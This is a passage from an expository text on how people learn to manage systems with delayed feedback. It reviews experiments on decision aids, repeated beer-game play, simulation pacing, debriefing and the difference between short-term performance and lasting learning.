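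Kayande and colleagues explain this by effort and guidance. Students who saw the best possible result reported trying harder, but it did not show them what to change. Corrections did, but students who received them reported less effort, perhaps because they could adjust their ratings without thinking about why. Students who received both had a reason to try harder and knew what to change. Between their first ratings and their ratings of the new donors, the weights behind their ratings also moved more than twice as far towards the true weights as those of students who received only one kind of feedback.

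Hsiao thought ordinary outcome feedback lacked a standard of comparison, which the best possible result provides. In this task, showing that result made much difference to later results only when people also received corrections. Hsiao's proposed beer game would not give corrections.

The size of the gain is uncertain. The groups were small, and some comparisons of learning used one-sided tests, which make it easier to call a difference significant. Kayande and colleagues left out nine of their 81 students because their first ratings were too inconsistent, so the results apply to people who already had a fairly steady way of judging. In the second campaign, students lost the aid and had to judge new donors at the same time, so some of those who had seen only corrections may have remembered good ratings for the old donors without learning the weights. The test came minutes after the training,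 so it is unclear how much of the gain would have lasted until the next day.

The students also did not have to wait for results or deal with the effects of their earlier decisions. The aid could correct them immediately because Kayande and colleagues had built the true weights into it. In a system with long delays, the corrections would have to come from a model that might be wrong, and people with firm beliefs might resist them. The charity experiment therefore shows how to teach a known rule so that people can use it without the aid.

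Consistent with this pattern, students whose weights had improved in the test without the aid were more likely to recommend it, while improvement that disappeared when the aid was removed made no detectable difference to their opinion. In the baseball experiments, by contrast, people's ratings of the feedback did not reflect how well it worked. When the charity students gave their opinions, they already knew how much money their campaigns had raised, which may have helped them judge the aid.

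Kayande and colleagues also describe how the timber company Weyerhaeuser introduced new instructions for cutting tree stems. Its foremen first used a simulator to cut a sample of stems by their old instructions and see the results. They then cut the same stems by the new instructions, and could try their own patterns. Because the stems were the same, any difference in profit came from the cutting. Mark Lembersky and Uli Chi reported in 1986 that the foremen readily accepted the new method, but this does not show how well they cut real trees without the simulator.

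## Practice, pace and workload in simulations

Weyerhaeuser's foremen could compare two ways of cutting the same stem because they were working on a simulator. Simulators can also shorten delays by running through months of consequences in minutes. In the warehouse example, stock swings from shortage to surplus and back in about three months, so a manager would see about four swings a year on the job but could go through dozens in an afternoon on a simulator.

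Compressing time shortens the wait for feedback but doesn't reduce the number of decisions made during that wait. The manager still places three more orders before the first one arrives, so working out which order caused a surplus is as hard as before. However, the simulation repeats the same cycle of shortage, heavy ordering and surplus often enough, and at short enough intervals, for the manager to notice the pattern.

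In some simulations, the clock keeps running while the player thinks. Halving the speed of these simulations gives the player twice as long for each decision but also halves the number of complete cycles in an hour, so a trainer with limited time has to choose between more cycles and more time to think in each one.

### Learning from stored cases

Instance-based learning theory, which Gonzalez used to explain why a skilled player's replay helped, also describes what people could gain from repetition. In *Instance-based learning in dynamic decision making*, Gonzalez, Lerch and Lebiere (2003) propose that people start with general rules of thumb and rely more on remembered cases as these accumulate. In their account, people judge each possible action by blending the results of similar cases, then update the value stored with their choice when its outcome arrives.

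Nguyen, McDonald and Gonzalez (2023), in *Credit Assignment*, give formulas for a simplified version that leaves out degrees of similarity:

activation = ln(sum of age^−*d*) + noise

chance of retrieval = e^(activation / *τ*) ÷ the total of the same quantity for all cases of that action

value of an action = sum of (chance of retrieval × result)

Age is the number of turns since a case occurred, and the sum covers every occurrence, so recent and frequent cases are easier to recall. The rate of forgetting, *d*, is usually 0.5. A smaller *τ* makes the strongest memory dominate more, and *τ* is about 0.35 at the usual settings.

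Suppose a manager with a half-empty shelf is thinking of ordering 7 units, as they have done twice before. Four turns ago it led to a surplus, which the manager rates 2 out of 10. One turn ago it seemed to go well, and the manager rates it 10. Without the noise, the recent case has an 88% chance of being retrieved and the older one 12%, so ordering 7 looks worth 0.88 × 10 + 0.12 × 2, or about 9.

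A delay harms learning here because the recent order has not arrived, so its rating of 10 reflects the results of earlier orders. The older case is the only one with a real result, but it gets little weight.

The theory also leaves open how the update should work when one outcome follows a series of decisions. Nguyen and colleagues call this part of the theory underdeveloped, and most researchers who used the theory had studied tasks with immediate feedback. Nguyen and colleagues compared several rules with the behaviour of people who searched a grid of 121 cells for the most valuable of four targets. Each person searched the same grid 40 times, with up to 31 moves each time and a small penalty for every move. In the harder grids, a less valuable target was much closer to the start than the best one was.

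One rule gave every move in a search equal credit for the target reached. Another gave slightly less credit to earlier moves. The third, a method from computer science called temporal difference learning, updates the value of each move without waiting for the search to end, using the estimated value of the next position. The table shows how often people and models reached the best target, and how often they did so by the shortest route.

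| | Easy grids: best target | Easy grids: shortest route | Hard grids: best target | Hard grids: shortest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who saw the grid | 71% | 66% | 48% | 43% |
| People who saw one cell at a time | 63% | 55% | 24% | 17% |
| Equal credit | 80% | 14% | 73% | 37% |
| Less credit for earlier moves | 79% | 18% | 67% | 42% |
| Temporal difference | 68% | 49% | 62% | 44% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that equal credit matches people best. The averages only partly support this, since on easy grids temporal difference learning comes closer on both measures. The course of learning is stronger evidence for equal credit. People found the best target fairly often from the start, as the equal-credit model did, while the temporal difference model began badly and later overtook them. But the equal-credit model rewards a wasted move as much as a useful one, which probably explains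 why it so rarely took the shortest route.

A manager who gave every recent order equal credit for an outcome would blame a surplus even on the correct orders. The manager's task is also harder than the grid task, in which each search ends and its result depends only on that search. Warehouse ordering is continuous, so each week's stock depends on both old and new orders.

### Twenty games instead of one

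People usually play the beer game once. In *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making*, Fu and Gonzalez had 20 people each play it 20 times. Each game lasted 52 simulated weeks, so each person placed 1,040 weekly orders. Everyone played the distributor, and a computer ran the other three positions. The wholesaler's orders rose from 4 cases to 8, returned to 4, fell to 2 and returned to 4. The timing of each change varied by up to two weeks from game to game.

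Half of the players thought aloud during games 1, 11 and 20, and Fu and Gonzalez counted what they mentioned when deciding how much to order. In a second experiment, another 20 people played with a simpler screen that showed only their own stock or backlog, the goods on order, the wholesaler's orders and the demand reaching the retailer.

| | Game 1 | Game 11 | Game 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost, full screen | $372 | $153 | $91 |
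| Average cost, simpler screen | $218 | $157 | $86 |
| Mentions of own stock or backlog, full screen | 16.9 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| Mentions of goods on order, full screen | 2.1 | 5.2 | 6.6 |
| Remarks about planning ahead, full screen | 0.5 | 4 | 7 |

With the full screen, costs fell by three-quarters over the 20 games. Goods on order rose from about 5% of the information players mentioned in the first game to 26% in the last. Most of Sterman's players had neglected goods on order, so practice seems to have corrected that mistake as well as reducing costs. Fu and Gonzalez take their results as evidence against the view that people lack the mental capacity to handle dynamic systems. Martin, Gonzalez and Lebiere had already reported that people can learn the beer game, and had built a preliminary instance-based model of how players make decisions.

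The simpler screen cut the cost of the first game by 41%, but by about the tenth game the two groups had reached the same level. Players with the full screen apparently needed those games to learn what to look at. The simpler screen stayed simple throughout, so its users never had to pick out the same information from a crowded display.

This version of the game was easier than Sterman's because the computer-run positions ordered only what their own customers ordered, so they did not amplify changes in demand as human players do. The distributor's stock therefore depended much more clearly on the distributor's own decisions. Demand also rose and fell in the same sequence every time. Fu and Gonzalez varied the timing so that players could not memorise the exact weeks, but a player who said that demand was about to rise may have remembered the sequence. Some of the gain may therefore be specific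 to this scenario.

Thinking aloud could also have contributed, since it improved control in some of the sugar factory experiments, although only half of the players did it and only in three games. The paper reports two different test values for the same comparison of costs, but the fall in costs is too large for this error to matter much.

### Fewer sessions at a slower pace

In an experiment published in 2004, Gonzalez tested whether people who will have to work fast need a lot of fast practice. She used the simulated water plant, where the clock runs while people decide which pumps to use, and randomly assigned 33 students to fast or slow practice. On each of the first two days, the slow group did two 24-minute runs and the fast group did six 8-minute runs. On the third day, everyone did six runs at the fast pace.

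The slow group did better on the third day, although they had never worked at that day's speed before. In the same total practice time, their four slow attempts had helped more than the fast group's twelve.

Gonzalez explains this by the cases people store. People with more time can consider more actions before choosing, so they store more varied cases and have a better chance of finding a good action. People in a hurry may keep repeating the first workable action they find. On the third day, the slow group could recall good decisions that the fast group had not had time to discover.

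*Task Workload and Cognitive Abilities in Dynamic Decision Making* reports a related experiment that also examined workload and ability. Gonzalez divided 51 students into three groups. The slow and fast groups followed the same schedule as before. The third group practised at the slow pace while also watching warning lights and gauges and responding to radio messages. Before starting, everyone took Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning with visual patterns. On the third day, everyone ran the plant at the fast pace without the extra tasks.

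Only the slow group improved significantly from practice to the test. Fast practice and extra tasks seem to have hindered learning about equally. The extra tasks took up attention rather than time, which fits the idea that people need spare attention to learn from a task while doing it. In the slow group, students with lower reasoning scores improved the most, and those with higher scores did best in both phases.

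Lerch's *Learning and Cognitive Modeling in Real-Time Dynamic Decision Making* (2002) similarly reports that time pressure and workload mainly hurt people with lower reasoning ability. He also found that people improved by following decision rules less closely, which is consistent with learning which actions suit which situations. Lerch helped develop Gonzalez's experiments, so the two accounts are not independent.

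The effects in the workload experiment were small in practical terms. Students were scored on the share of the water they moved out before its deadline, and they averaged 84% in practice and 88% in the test. A program that chose pumps at random, but never left one idle, scored 83%. Even after two days, most students did not score far above that.

The two experiments may also share participants. The statistics for the slow and fast groups in the later experiment imply 33 people, the same number as in the earlier one, and the schedules match, so it would be safer not to count them as two separate confirmations. No one in the later experiment did the extra tasks on the third day, although Gonzalez's later summary describes that day as a test under workload. The result shows that extra tasks are a poor preparation for working fast, but it doesn't show how best to prepare someone who will have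 to do several jobs at once.

The pace of a simulation matters most when players have little time to decide. Players of Sterman's simulated investment economy could take as long as they liked over each decision, and they still produced large cycles. More time lets people consider more actions, but they will still choose badly if they judge each action by the results of a different one.

### Raising the difficulty in steps

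Another way to reduce the workload is to start with an easier system. A trainer could remove the delay, let people master the rest and then put the delay back. In *Improving understanding, learning, and performances of novices in dynamic managerial simulation games*, Yasarcan (2010) reported that people who had stopped improving at a complex game could improve further by playing simpler versions.

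Özgün and Barlas (2013), in *Complexity-Based Gaming Approach to Improve Learning from Simulation Games*, ran a controlled test in which 50 students played their T-shirt factory simulation. The full version had a seven-day delay, a feedback loop and uneven production capacity, while the simplest version had none of these. Each of five groups of ten played eleven games and ended with two rounds of the full version.

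| Practice before the last two games | Result in the last two games |
|---|---|
| Full version throughout | Best |
| Full version, then simpler versions in mixed order | Second best, though not detectably behind the best |
| Gradual rise from a fairly simple version | Third, not detectably behind the mixed order |
| Full version, then a steep rise from the simplest version | Clearly worse than the mixed order |
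| Full version, then a gentler rise from a harder starting point | Clearly worse than the mixed order |

None of the rising sequences worked better than plain repetition. The comparison between the mixed order and the steep rise is the most surprising, because the two groups played the same games in a different order. Students who had played only the full version also gave more correct answers about how the factory worked, though the evidence for this is weaker.

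Özgün and Barlas suggest two reasons for the advantage of the mixed order. Students in that group did not know what was coming, so they may have stayed ready for a hard game. The steep-rise group had just played a version with a four-day delay, and the resulting swings may have made them too cautious in the full game. A simpler reason may explain why none of the rising sequences helped. In each of them the delay grew from two days or less to seven, so a habit that worked in an early version was wrong in a later one. Similarly, the right total on the shelf and on order in the warehouse is 16 units with one-week deliveries but 24 with three-week ones.

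This result does not refute Yasarcan, whose players had already stopped improving. Özgün and Barlas moved three of their groups to simpler versions after only three full games, while the students who stayed with the full version kept improving quickly until about the sixth. Simpler versions may still help someone who is stuck. The groups were also small, and Özgün and Barlas removed two players with very poor results and replaced one extreme score. The findings are therefore tentative, but they give trainers no reason to leave the delay out at the start if the training is meant to teach people to handle it.

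### Practising with the wrong idea of the delay

Practice can also make people settle on a bad policy. Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman (2009), in *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning*, showed how this can happen, using four computer models of a decision-maker who learns by trial and error. All four models found the best policy when the assumed delay was correct. When it was wrong, they learned much more slowly, and in many cases they kept changing policy or settled on a worse one.

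An earlier version of the work, by Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman, in *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*, gives the details. A plant manager divides 100 units of staff time between three activities, and output follows this rule:

output = *A*^½ × *B*^⅓ × *C*^⅙

The best split gives half of the time to *A*, a third to *B* and a sixth to *C*. There is only one peak, and nothing about the plant changes, so this is an easy problem. The four simulated managers differed in how they learned:

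- The simplest gave more time to whatever had gone with high output.
- Another tried small random changes and kept those that helped.
- A third worked out which activities tended to rise and fall with output.
- The most sophisticated knew the form of the rule and estimated its exponents from all past data.

Without a delay, the four simulated managers reached between 94% and nearly 100% of the best output after 240 periods. Splitting the time at random, without learning, gave 74.5%. Rahmandad and colleagues then delayed the effect of *A* by up to 16 periods, while the simulated managers still treated it as immediate. As the delay grew, all four fell below the level reached by splitting time at random without learning.

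In 3,000 further runs with varied settings, each extra period by which learners misjudged the delay was associated with a loss of 0.7 to 2.6 percentage points of the best output. The most sophisticated learner still had the highest average output, but it lost the most for each period of error because it used more of the data, which paired results with the wrong decisions.

Rahmandad and colleagues give the example of a manager who expects process improvement to pay off in three months when it takes a year. After three months, output is lower because staff have spent production time on improvement. The manager concludes that the programme has failed and moves people back to production. Output rises at once, which seems to confirm the decision. Later, machines break down and output falls again. If the manager has been shifting staff slowly, they eventually reach a point where a change in either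 direction appears to make things worse. The manager takes this for the best balance and stops experimenting.

A person might have revised their belief about the delay, which these simulated managers could not do, but nothing in the managers' results would have prompted a person to do so. Experiments with people are consistent with this. Rahmandad and Gary found that long delays drew people towards strategies with quick returns, and *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, also based on a simulated service firm, reports that most people with long delays converged on the inefficient strategy. Random variation in results hurt learning only when delays were short, so reducing it would probably help little when delays are long.

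Fu and Gonzalez's players avoided this problem, probably because their game made the delay easier to discover. The screen showed the goods on order, and players could watch them arrive. Each game also started afresh, so players could try a different policy without inheriting the surplus from the last one. Practice can be enough under these conditions, but it is more likely to teach the wrong policy when the delay is hidden, when a bad decision brings a quick benefit, and when the same system continues without resetting.

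A trainer can reduce that risk by stating the length of the delay before practice begins. People should also keep each policy for longer than the delay before judging it. In the warehouse, a new ordering rule cannot affect the shelf for three weeks, so a manager who changes rules every two weeks will replace each one before seeing its effect. A benchmark score after each game would also help because it would show people who have stopped experimenting that much better results are possible, though it would not show them that their mistake is in the delay they assumed.

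## Debriefing after the task

People who misjudge how long their actions take to have an effect may never question their estimate during practice, because their results can seem to confirm it. A debriefing is a guided review, held after a trial, of what happened and why, and it gives them a chance to find the mistake. They review their own decisions once at least some of the delayed effects are known. The US Army has used debriefings for decades, calling them after-action reviews, and hospitals and airlines increasingly use them too.

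### From the decision to its effect

Suppose the warehouse manager who ignored goods on order sits down with a facilitator at the start of week 8, with 18 units in stock instead of the intended 12. They could work through four steps:

1. They reconstruct the decisions from the records, including what the manager could see at the time. In week 1 the shelf held 6 units, another 18 were on order, and the manager ordered 7.
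2. They compare what the manager expected with what happened. The manager expected stock to reach 12 and stay there. It reached 12 in week 4, then rose to 15, 17 and 18.
3. They trace the difference through the delays and feedback loops. The 7 units ordered in week 1 arrived during week 4, and the orders for 6 and 5 arrived over the next two weeks. The manager placed all three orders because the shelf looked short, and it went on looking short because none of them could reach it for three weeks.
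4. They agree on what to do next time. The manager will count goods on order before ordering more, and will wait at least three weeks before judging a new rule.

Many after-action reviews leave out most of the third step. In *After-Action Reviews and Long-Term Performance*, Muñoz, Cortéz and colleagues (2022) trained students to escape from a simulated burning building. After each practice session, a facilitator asked what the students had intended, what had happened, which actions had helped, which had got in the way, what they intended to do next time, and what would make them more likely to do it. Each practice session lasted five minutes at most, so students could often tell which actions had hurt them. The warehouse manager could answer all six questions and still blame the surplus in week 5 on the week 4 order, even though that order was correct. When effects are slow, someone in the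 discussion has to know about the delay and bring it up.

### Showing a solution or explaining the system

The management scholar Hassan Qudrat-Ullah distinguishes two kinds of debriefing. In outcome-oriented debriefing, participants see an expert solution, recall their own decisions and compare the two. In process-oriented debriefing, the facilitator explains the system's structure, including its feedback loops and delays, and shows how that structure produced the results.

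An outcome-oriented debriefing would show the warehouse manager that an expert ordered 4 units every week and kept stock at 12. The manager could copy this immediately, but might not know what to order from a different starting position. A process-oriented debriefing would trace each order until it reached the shelf, as in the third step above. This takes longer, and the manager still has to work out an ordering rule from the explanation.

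Qudrat-Ullah (2016), in *Improving Decision Making and Learning in Dynamic Tasks*, suggests that an expert solution may be enough for a familiar, well-structured task. He expected an explanation of the process to work better when a task involves uncertainty, because it can correct misconceptions. He also expected the explanation to slow people down, because they would spend time working out how the system behaved instead of imitating an expert's solution.

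Both kinds of debriefing resemble help that people can receive before a task. An expert solution is much like a demonstration, and a process-oriented debriefing contains a structural explanation. Timing could still matter, because someone who has just built too many ships can connect the explanation to their own decisions, and the bad result gives them a reason to doubt their mental model.

### The fishing-fleet experiments

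Qudrat-Ullah tested debriefing with a simulated fishing company. Each year, participants ordered new ships and decided how much of the fleet to use, aiming to maximize profit. As in Moxnes's fishery, good early catches encourage people to build too large a fleet. Catch per ship does not fall in proportion to the number of fish, so it can be a poor guide to how many are left.

*Debriefing can reduce misperceptions of feedback* (Qudrat-Ullah, 2007) reports an experiment that compared people who had a debriefing with people who did not. The debriefed group performed better, knew more about the system, developed better rules of thumb and made decisions faster. The experiment did not compare different kinds of debriefing.

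In the 2016 experiment, Qudrat-Ullah randomly assigned executive MBA students from three Canadian universities to three groups. Everyone completed a training trial and then two formal trials, each lasting 30 periods. Between the formal trials, the control group took a short break without discussing the task. The other two groups had scripted debriefing discussions, one outcome-oriented and the other process-oriented.

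Afterwards, everyone answered 14 questions about how pairs of variables were related. They also described their strategies for ordering and using ships, and two experts graded the descriptions. Both debriefed groups performed better than the control group. The process-oriented group performed best and scored highest on both knowledge tests. The control group's knowledge did not improve detectably.

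The finding about decision time is too uncertain to use because accounts of it conflict. According to the results section, the process-oriented group spent less time on decisions than the outcome-oriented group, the opposite of what Qudrat-Ullah had predicted. This may be because people who understand the system have less to work out each year. But the paper's abstract reports no difference in decision time, and a separate online abstract for *Improving Decision Making and Learning in Dynamic Tasks* says that outcome-oriented debriefing made people more efficient.

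The findings about performance and knowledge are more consistent within the paper, but they have other weaknesses. Qudrat-Ullah gives the sample as "93 to 99" people, although the statistics imply 99. He reports p-values, which indicate how surprising a difference would be if debriefing had no effect, but not the groups' average scores. Readers therefore can't tell whether process-oriented debriefing raised profits a little or a lot. The performance score also averages the two formal trials, although the first came before the debriefing.

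The second trial came straight after the debriefing and used the same task, so it measured neither retention nor transfer. The control group had no discussion, so some of the debriefed groups' advantage may have come from spending longer talking and thinking about the task. No group did significantly better than the benchmark rule, and without the scores we can't tell how close the groups came to it.

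The ranking of the two kinds is less clear in another of his reports, *Improving Human Performance in Dynamic Tasks through Debriefing* (Qudrat-Ullah, 2015). In the experiment it summarises, process-oriented debriefing led to better structural knowledge and transfer, but the two groups' rules of thumb were equally good. One sentence is missing a verb, but it seems to mean that the outcome-oriented group performed better on the task itself. If so, an expert solution may be more useful for improving the next attempt at the same task, and an explanation for preparing people for a different task.

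Qudrat-Ullah returned to the comparison in a book published in 2020. York University's news outlet YFile reports that process-oriented debriefing again did better, and describes the task as managing a fishing fleet. *The Experimental Approach*, the book's chapter on methods, instead describes a simulation of the HIV/AIDS epidemic. A different task would make the book a useful second test, but if the task was fishing, as before, the data may be the same too. All of this evidence comes from one researcher, and others still need to repeat the comparison.

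### Help before, during and after the task

Debriefing can also add to the benefit of earlier help. In *Yes we can*, Qudrat-Ullah (2014) compared three groups with a facilitator who could offer information, strategies and rules of thumb. The first group received help only before the task, the second before and during it, and the third before, during and after it. The third group did best, followed by the second. Contrary to Qudrat-Ullah's hypothesis, the first group performed poorly.

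This fits the earlier experiments in which people heard an explanation or received a good rule and then failed to use it. A facilitator who is present during and after the task can notice when someone isn't using the advice and remind them of it. However, each group received more help than the one before it, so the experiment cannot show whether the timing of the help mattered or only the amount. A fairer test would give every group the same total time with the facilitator and vary when it took place.

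Process-oriented debriefing also requires someone who knows how the system works, and many business simulators hide their models. *Improving Instructional Simulation With Structural Debriefing* (Pavlov, Saeed and Robinson, 2015) proposes an eight-step procedure for learning about the causes, feedback loops, accumulations and delays inside such a simulator. In a pilot study, undergraduates took three academic terms to complete all eight steps for a popular operations management teaching simulation. Pavlov and colleagues point out that other simulations may not need every step or as much time. The pilot shows that students can work out a hidden structure, but not how much this improves their decisions.

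### Debriefings in other kinds of work

There is much more evidence about debriefing in general. In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 samples from 31 studies; most of the samples were from medicine. They counted a session as a debriefing only if it involved participants actively, aimed at improvement rather than appraisal, concerned specific events and drew on more than one source of information. These criteria would exclude a coach simply telling people what to do better, or an expert solution on a handout.

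On average, performance was 0.67 standard deviations better with debriefing than in the comparison conditions (*d* = 0.67). Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe this as a 25% improvement in performance, but their percentages match changes in rank. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of this size moves an average person from the middle of the comparison group to above 75% of it, which does not necessarily mean that costs or errors fall by a quarter.

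Three studies had extremely large effects. One, Qudrat-Ullah's 2007 experiment, had a *d* of 2.83, which would place the average debriefed participant above more than 99% of the control group. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found nothing in the studies' design or subject that explained the large effects. They judged the overall pattern to be the same when the three studies were excluded, but several differences between types of debriefing shrink or disappear.

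| Type of debriefing | Samples | Average *d* | Average *d* without the three extreme studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 46 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| With a facilitator | 34 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Without a facilitator | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Highly structured | 13 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Moderately structured | 18 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| With video or other electronic aids | 33 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Without such aids | 6 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
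| Aimed at the team, scored by team results | 10 | 1.20 | 0.55 |
| Aimed at the team, scored by individual results | 6 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The evidence that debriefing helps is stronger than the evidence for any advice about how to do it. The apparent benefit of matching the measure to the team falls from 0.79 to 0.14, and the apparent benefit of a facilitator depends on a comparison with only two samples that had none. Studies that used objective measures found smaller effects (0.58) than studies that used ratings (1.07), which is a reason to expect a smaller benefit than the headline average.

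Practice could also account for part of the gain, because people may improve on a second attempt without any debriefing. In 29 of the 46 samples, researchers compared people only with their own earlier performance. The other 17 samples had a separate control group and a similar average effect, so practice probably does not explain most of the gain. Many studies did not assign people at random, which leaves some doubt about whether debriefing caused the gain.

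A later, larger review, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021), combined 61 studies and found a somewhat larger average effect (*d* = 0.79). This figure covers several training outcomes, including attitudes and knowledge, while Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's covers performance alone. Debriefs worked better when they matched the individual or team being trained and when they used an objective record of the event, such as a video. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli had found no clear benefit from electronic aids.

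Keiser and Arthur found that team reviews worked especially well when the team led its own discussion. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary for child welfare agencies, reports that individual reviews worked better when an expert led them, and that reviews longer than 20 minutes were more effective for individuals than for teams. Keiser and Arthur also found that highly structured reviews worked better in the military, while more and less structured reviews worked about equally well in healthcare, so the summary's advice that structure does not matter is too simple.

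### Few reviews of slow systems

These averages offer little guidance on long delays. Most of the studies Tannenbaum and Cerasoli included concern tasks such as resuscitation, surgery, anaesthesia and teamwork in simulators, where people can often see the effect of an action within minutes. Of the 31 studies, only Qudrat-Ullah's fishing fleet simulation clearly involves a system that responds over years, and it compressed those years into one session. Its result is also one of the three extreme ones excluded from the more cautious average of 0.54. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli add that earlier researchers had not adequately studied how soon after an event to hold a review.

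Newer trials have not filled this gap. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Impacts of after-action reviews on mathematical learning performance*, randomly assigned 125 ninth-grade students to reviews with general questions, reviews with specific questions, or no review. Reviews after solving mathematics problems improved the students' performance, and general questions engaged them more than specific ones. However, students can check the answer to a mathematics problem at once. Muñoz and colleagues also assigned people at random in the fire simulation, and the reviewed group had no significant advantage about 12 weeks later. The test came long after training, but the effects of each decision still appeared within minutes.

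Delayed outcomes limit what a debrief can achieve. Surgeons who debrief after an operation usually remember what they did and can see at least its first results. A manager who reviews a ten-year investment at its end may have forgotten the reasons for it, and colleagues who took part may have left. A review after one year is easier to arrange, but the manager may then judge the investment by results that earlier decisions produced.

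### Knowing how it turned out

If a debriefing waits for the outcome, hindsight bias and outcome bias can also lead people to the wrong lesson, even when everyone has the facts. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the person could reasonably have known.

Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Beyth, in *I Knew It Would Happen* (1975), asked people to estimate the chances of various events, and later asked them to recall their estimates. People tended to remember giving higher chances than they had to events they believed had happened. Baron and Hershey, in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), gave people descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, along with the information available to the decision-maker. People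 rated the same decision as better when it had turned out well.

Outcome bias is more likely to mislead reviewers when outcomes are delayed. If the warehouse manager held a review at the start of week 4, when stock was exactly on target, the reviewers would probably approve the excessive orders of weeks 1 to 3. An organisation that reviews only its failures would not meet until the surplus appeared a week later, and would probably start with the most recent order, although earlier orders caused the surplus.

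Hindsight bias can distort the comparison between expected and actual results. Reviewers often ask people what they had expected, but by then people know the outcome and may adjust their answers to fit it. For example, a manager might honestly say that a surplus had seemed likely all along. Reviewers would then find no gap between expectation and result, and nothing wrong with the manager's understanding of the system.

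### Writing predictions down

A manager can protect against this by recording a prediction when making the decision, with a number, a date and the reasoning. In week 1, the manager might write, "Stock will reach 12 by week 4 and stay there, because this order fills the gap." The prediction turns out to be right for week 4 but 3 units too low for week 5. Since sales have not changed, the error must be in what the manager expected to arrive.

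Predictions about intermediate steps are even more useful when the final result is far away. If the manager also had to predict each week's deliveries, they would write 6, 6, 6 and 7 for weeks 1 to 4. Doing so would draw their attention to the goods already on order, possibly before they placed the order for 7. They could also check part of their reasoning against the first three deliveries before the surplus appeared.

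The evidence for recording predictions is mostly indirect. Fischhoff and Beyth needed the original estimates to detect the change in people's memories, so a record preserves information that memory can lose. Keiser and Arthur's finding that objective records improve reviews also supports recording predictions, although a video records what people did, not what they expected. Neither result shows that managers who write predictions down make better decisions later. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli list reviews held before an event among the practices that researchers had not studied enough, and such a review would be a natural time to record predictions.

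A written prediction also does less to prevent outcome bias. A sound decision can turn out worse than predicted through bad luck, and reviewers who know the result may still condemn it. They can reduce this risk by assessing the decision from the original record before they learn the result. In a system with long delays, they can do this before anyone knows the result, then check the prediction once it falls due.

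People also need to feel safe writing honest predictions, without fearing that these will count against them. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli excluded performance appraisals from their definition of debriefing partly because people become defensive and share less when they expect punishment. A manager who fears punishment could write that stock "should improve over the coming period", which almost any result would confirm.

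## Which gains last and carry over to new tasks

An organisation that trains managers wants them to make good decisions months later, when the trainer has gone and conditions may have changed. Most experiments on delayed feedback end much sooner. For example, Qudrat-Ullah tested people straight after their debriefing, and most researchers who studied decision aids never took the aid away. People did better for a while in many of these experiments, but that is weaker evidence of learning than it seems.

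### Good practice scores can mislead

*Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of experiments on this problem. It defines performance as what a trainer can observe during training or immediately afterwards, and learning as relatively permanent changes that support retention and transfer.

Learning can happen without any visible improvement. In 1930, Tolman and Honzik put rats in a maze every day for 17 days. One group found no food at the end until day 11, and before then made as many errors as rats that never got food. Once the food appeared, their errors fell immediately to about the level of rats that had found food there from the start, because they had been learning the maze all along.

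Performance can also improve without much learning. In a 1968 experiment by Baker, people practised following a target with a joystick, some while another person physically guided their movements. The guided group did better during training and shortly afterwards. Six weeks later, they did worse than people who had practised unaided, and no better than people who had only watched.

Help of this kind may hold back learning because people no longer have to produce the answer themselves. Memory experiments show the same reversal. Wheeler, Ewers and Buonanno (2003) had one group study a list of 40 words five times, while another studied it once and then tried to recall it four times. The first group remembered far more after five minutes but less after a week. By then it had forgotten about 75% of what it knew at five minutes, compared with about 30% for the group that had practised recall.

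A decision aid that tells the warehouse manager what to order resembles physical guidance, so there is reason to expect a similar drop in performance when the aid is removed. The charity students who saw only corrections lost almost all their advantage without the aid, which fits this pattern. But someone who misses a target with a joystick sees the error at once and can learn from it, whereas a manager who ignores goods on order sees nothing wrong for weeks. Unaided practice may therefore teach the manager very little. Where feedback is slow, trainers probably have to stop supplying the answer but still give people a quick way to check their own.

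Varied practice can also lower scores at first and raise them later. In 1978, Kerr and Booth had some children throw beanbags at a target from two feet and four feet away, and others only from three feet. When everyone later threw from three feet, the children who had never practised at that distance were more accurate. In a 1997 experiment closer to the manager's job, Van Merriënboer and colleagues had people look for faults in a simulated chemical plant. Those who practised on more varied problems made more errors in training but solved more new problems afterwards. Variety does not always help, though. In the T-shirt factory, practice on a mixture of versions worked no better than repeating the full version.

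Learners are poor judges of which gains last and carry over to new tasks. In one survey that Soderstrom and Bjork describe, 93% of students thought studying something in one block was more effective than spreading the work out, but hundreds of experiments have found the opposite.

### Four tests of a remedy

Suppose the warehouse manager has been using a screen that projects future stock. A researcher could test what the screen achieved in four ways, from the easiest to pass to the hardest:

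- With the help, the manager places orders while using the screen. A good result shows that the manager and the screen work well together.
- Just after the help ends, the manager places the next few orders without it. The manager must now have remembered something, though it may be only a few particular orders.
- After an interval, the manager returns to the same warehouse without the screen several months later. Fresh memories of the training can no longer explain a good result.
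- On a new task, the manager runs a warehouse with five-week deliveries, or decides how many staff to recruit when each needs three months' training. Remembering the old numbers will not help here.

The order is only approximate. A researcher can test people on a new task minutes after training, and someone who passes may remember nothing a month later. The most convincing test would use a new task long after training.

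A test scored on outcomes has to run longer than the delay. In the warehouse, a manager who counts goods on order and one who ignores them would get the same score on a three-week test based on stock. The tester could instead score the orders themselves.

### Carrying learning to another system

A new task can differ from the original in its setting, the relations between its parts or its goal. Each kind of change places different demands on what people have learned.

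Bent Bakken, then a doctoral student at MIT, built two simulations with the same underlying model but different settings, commercial property and oil tankers. In good years, investors order new buildings or ships without allowing enough for what others are ordering. Construction takes years, so the new buildings or ships all arrive together and cause a long slump. Players invested for 40 simulated years and tried to maximize profit.

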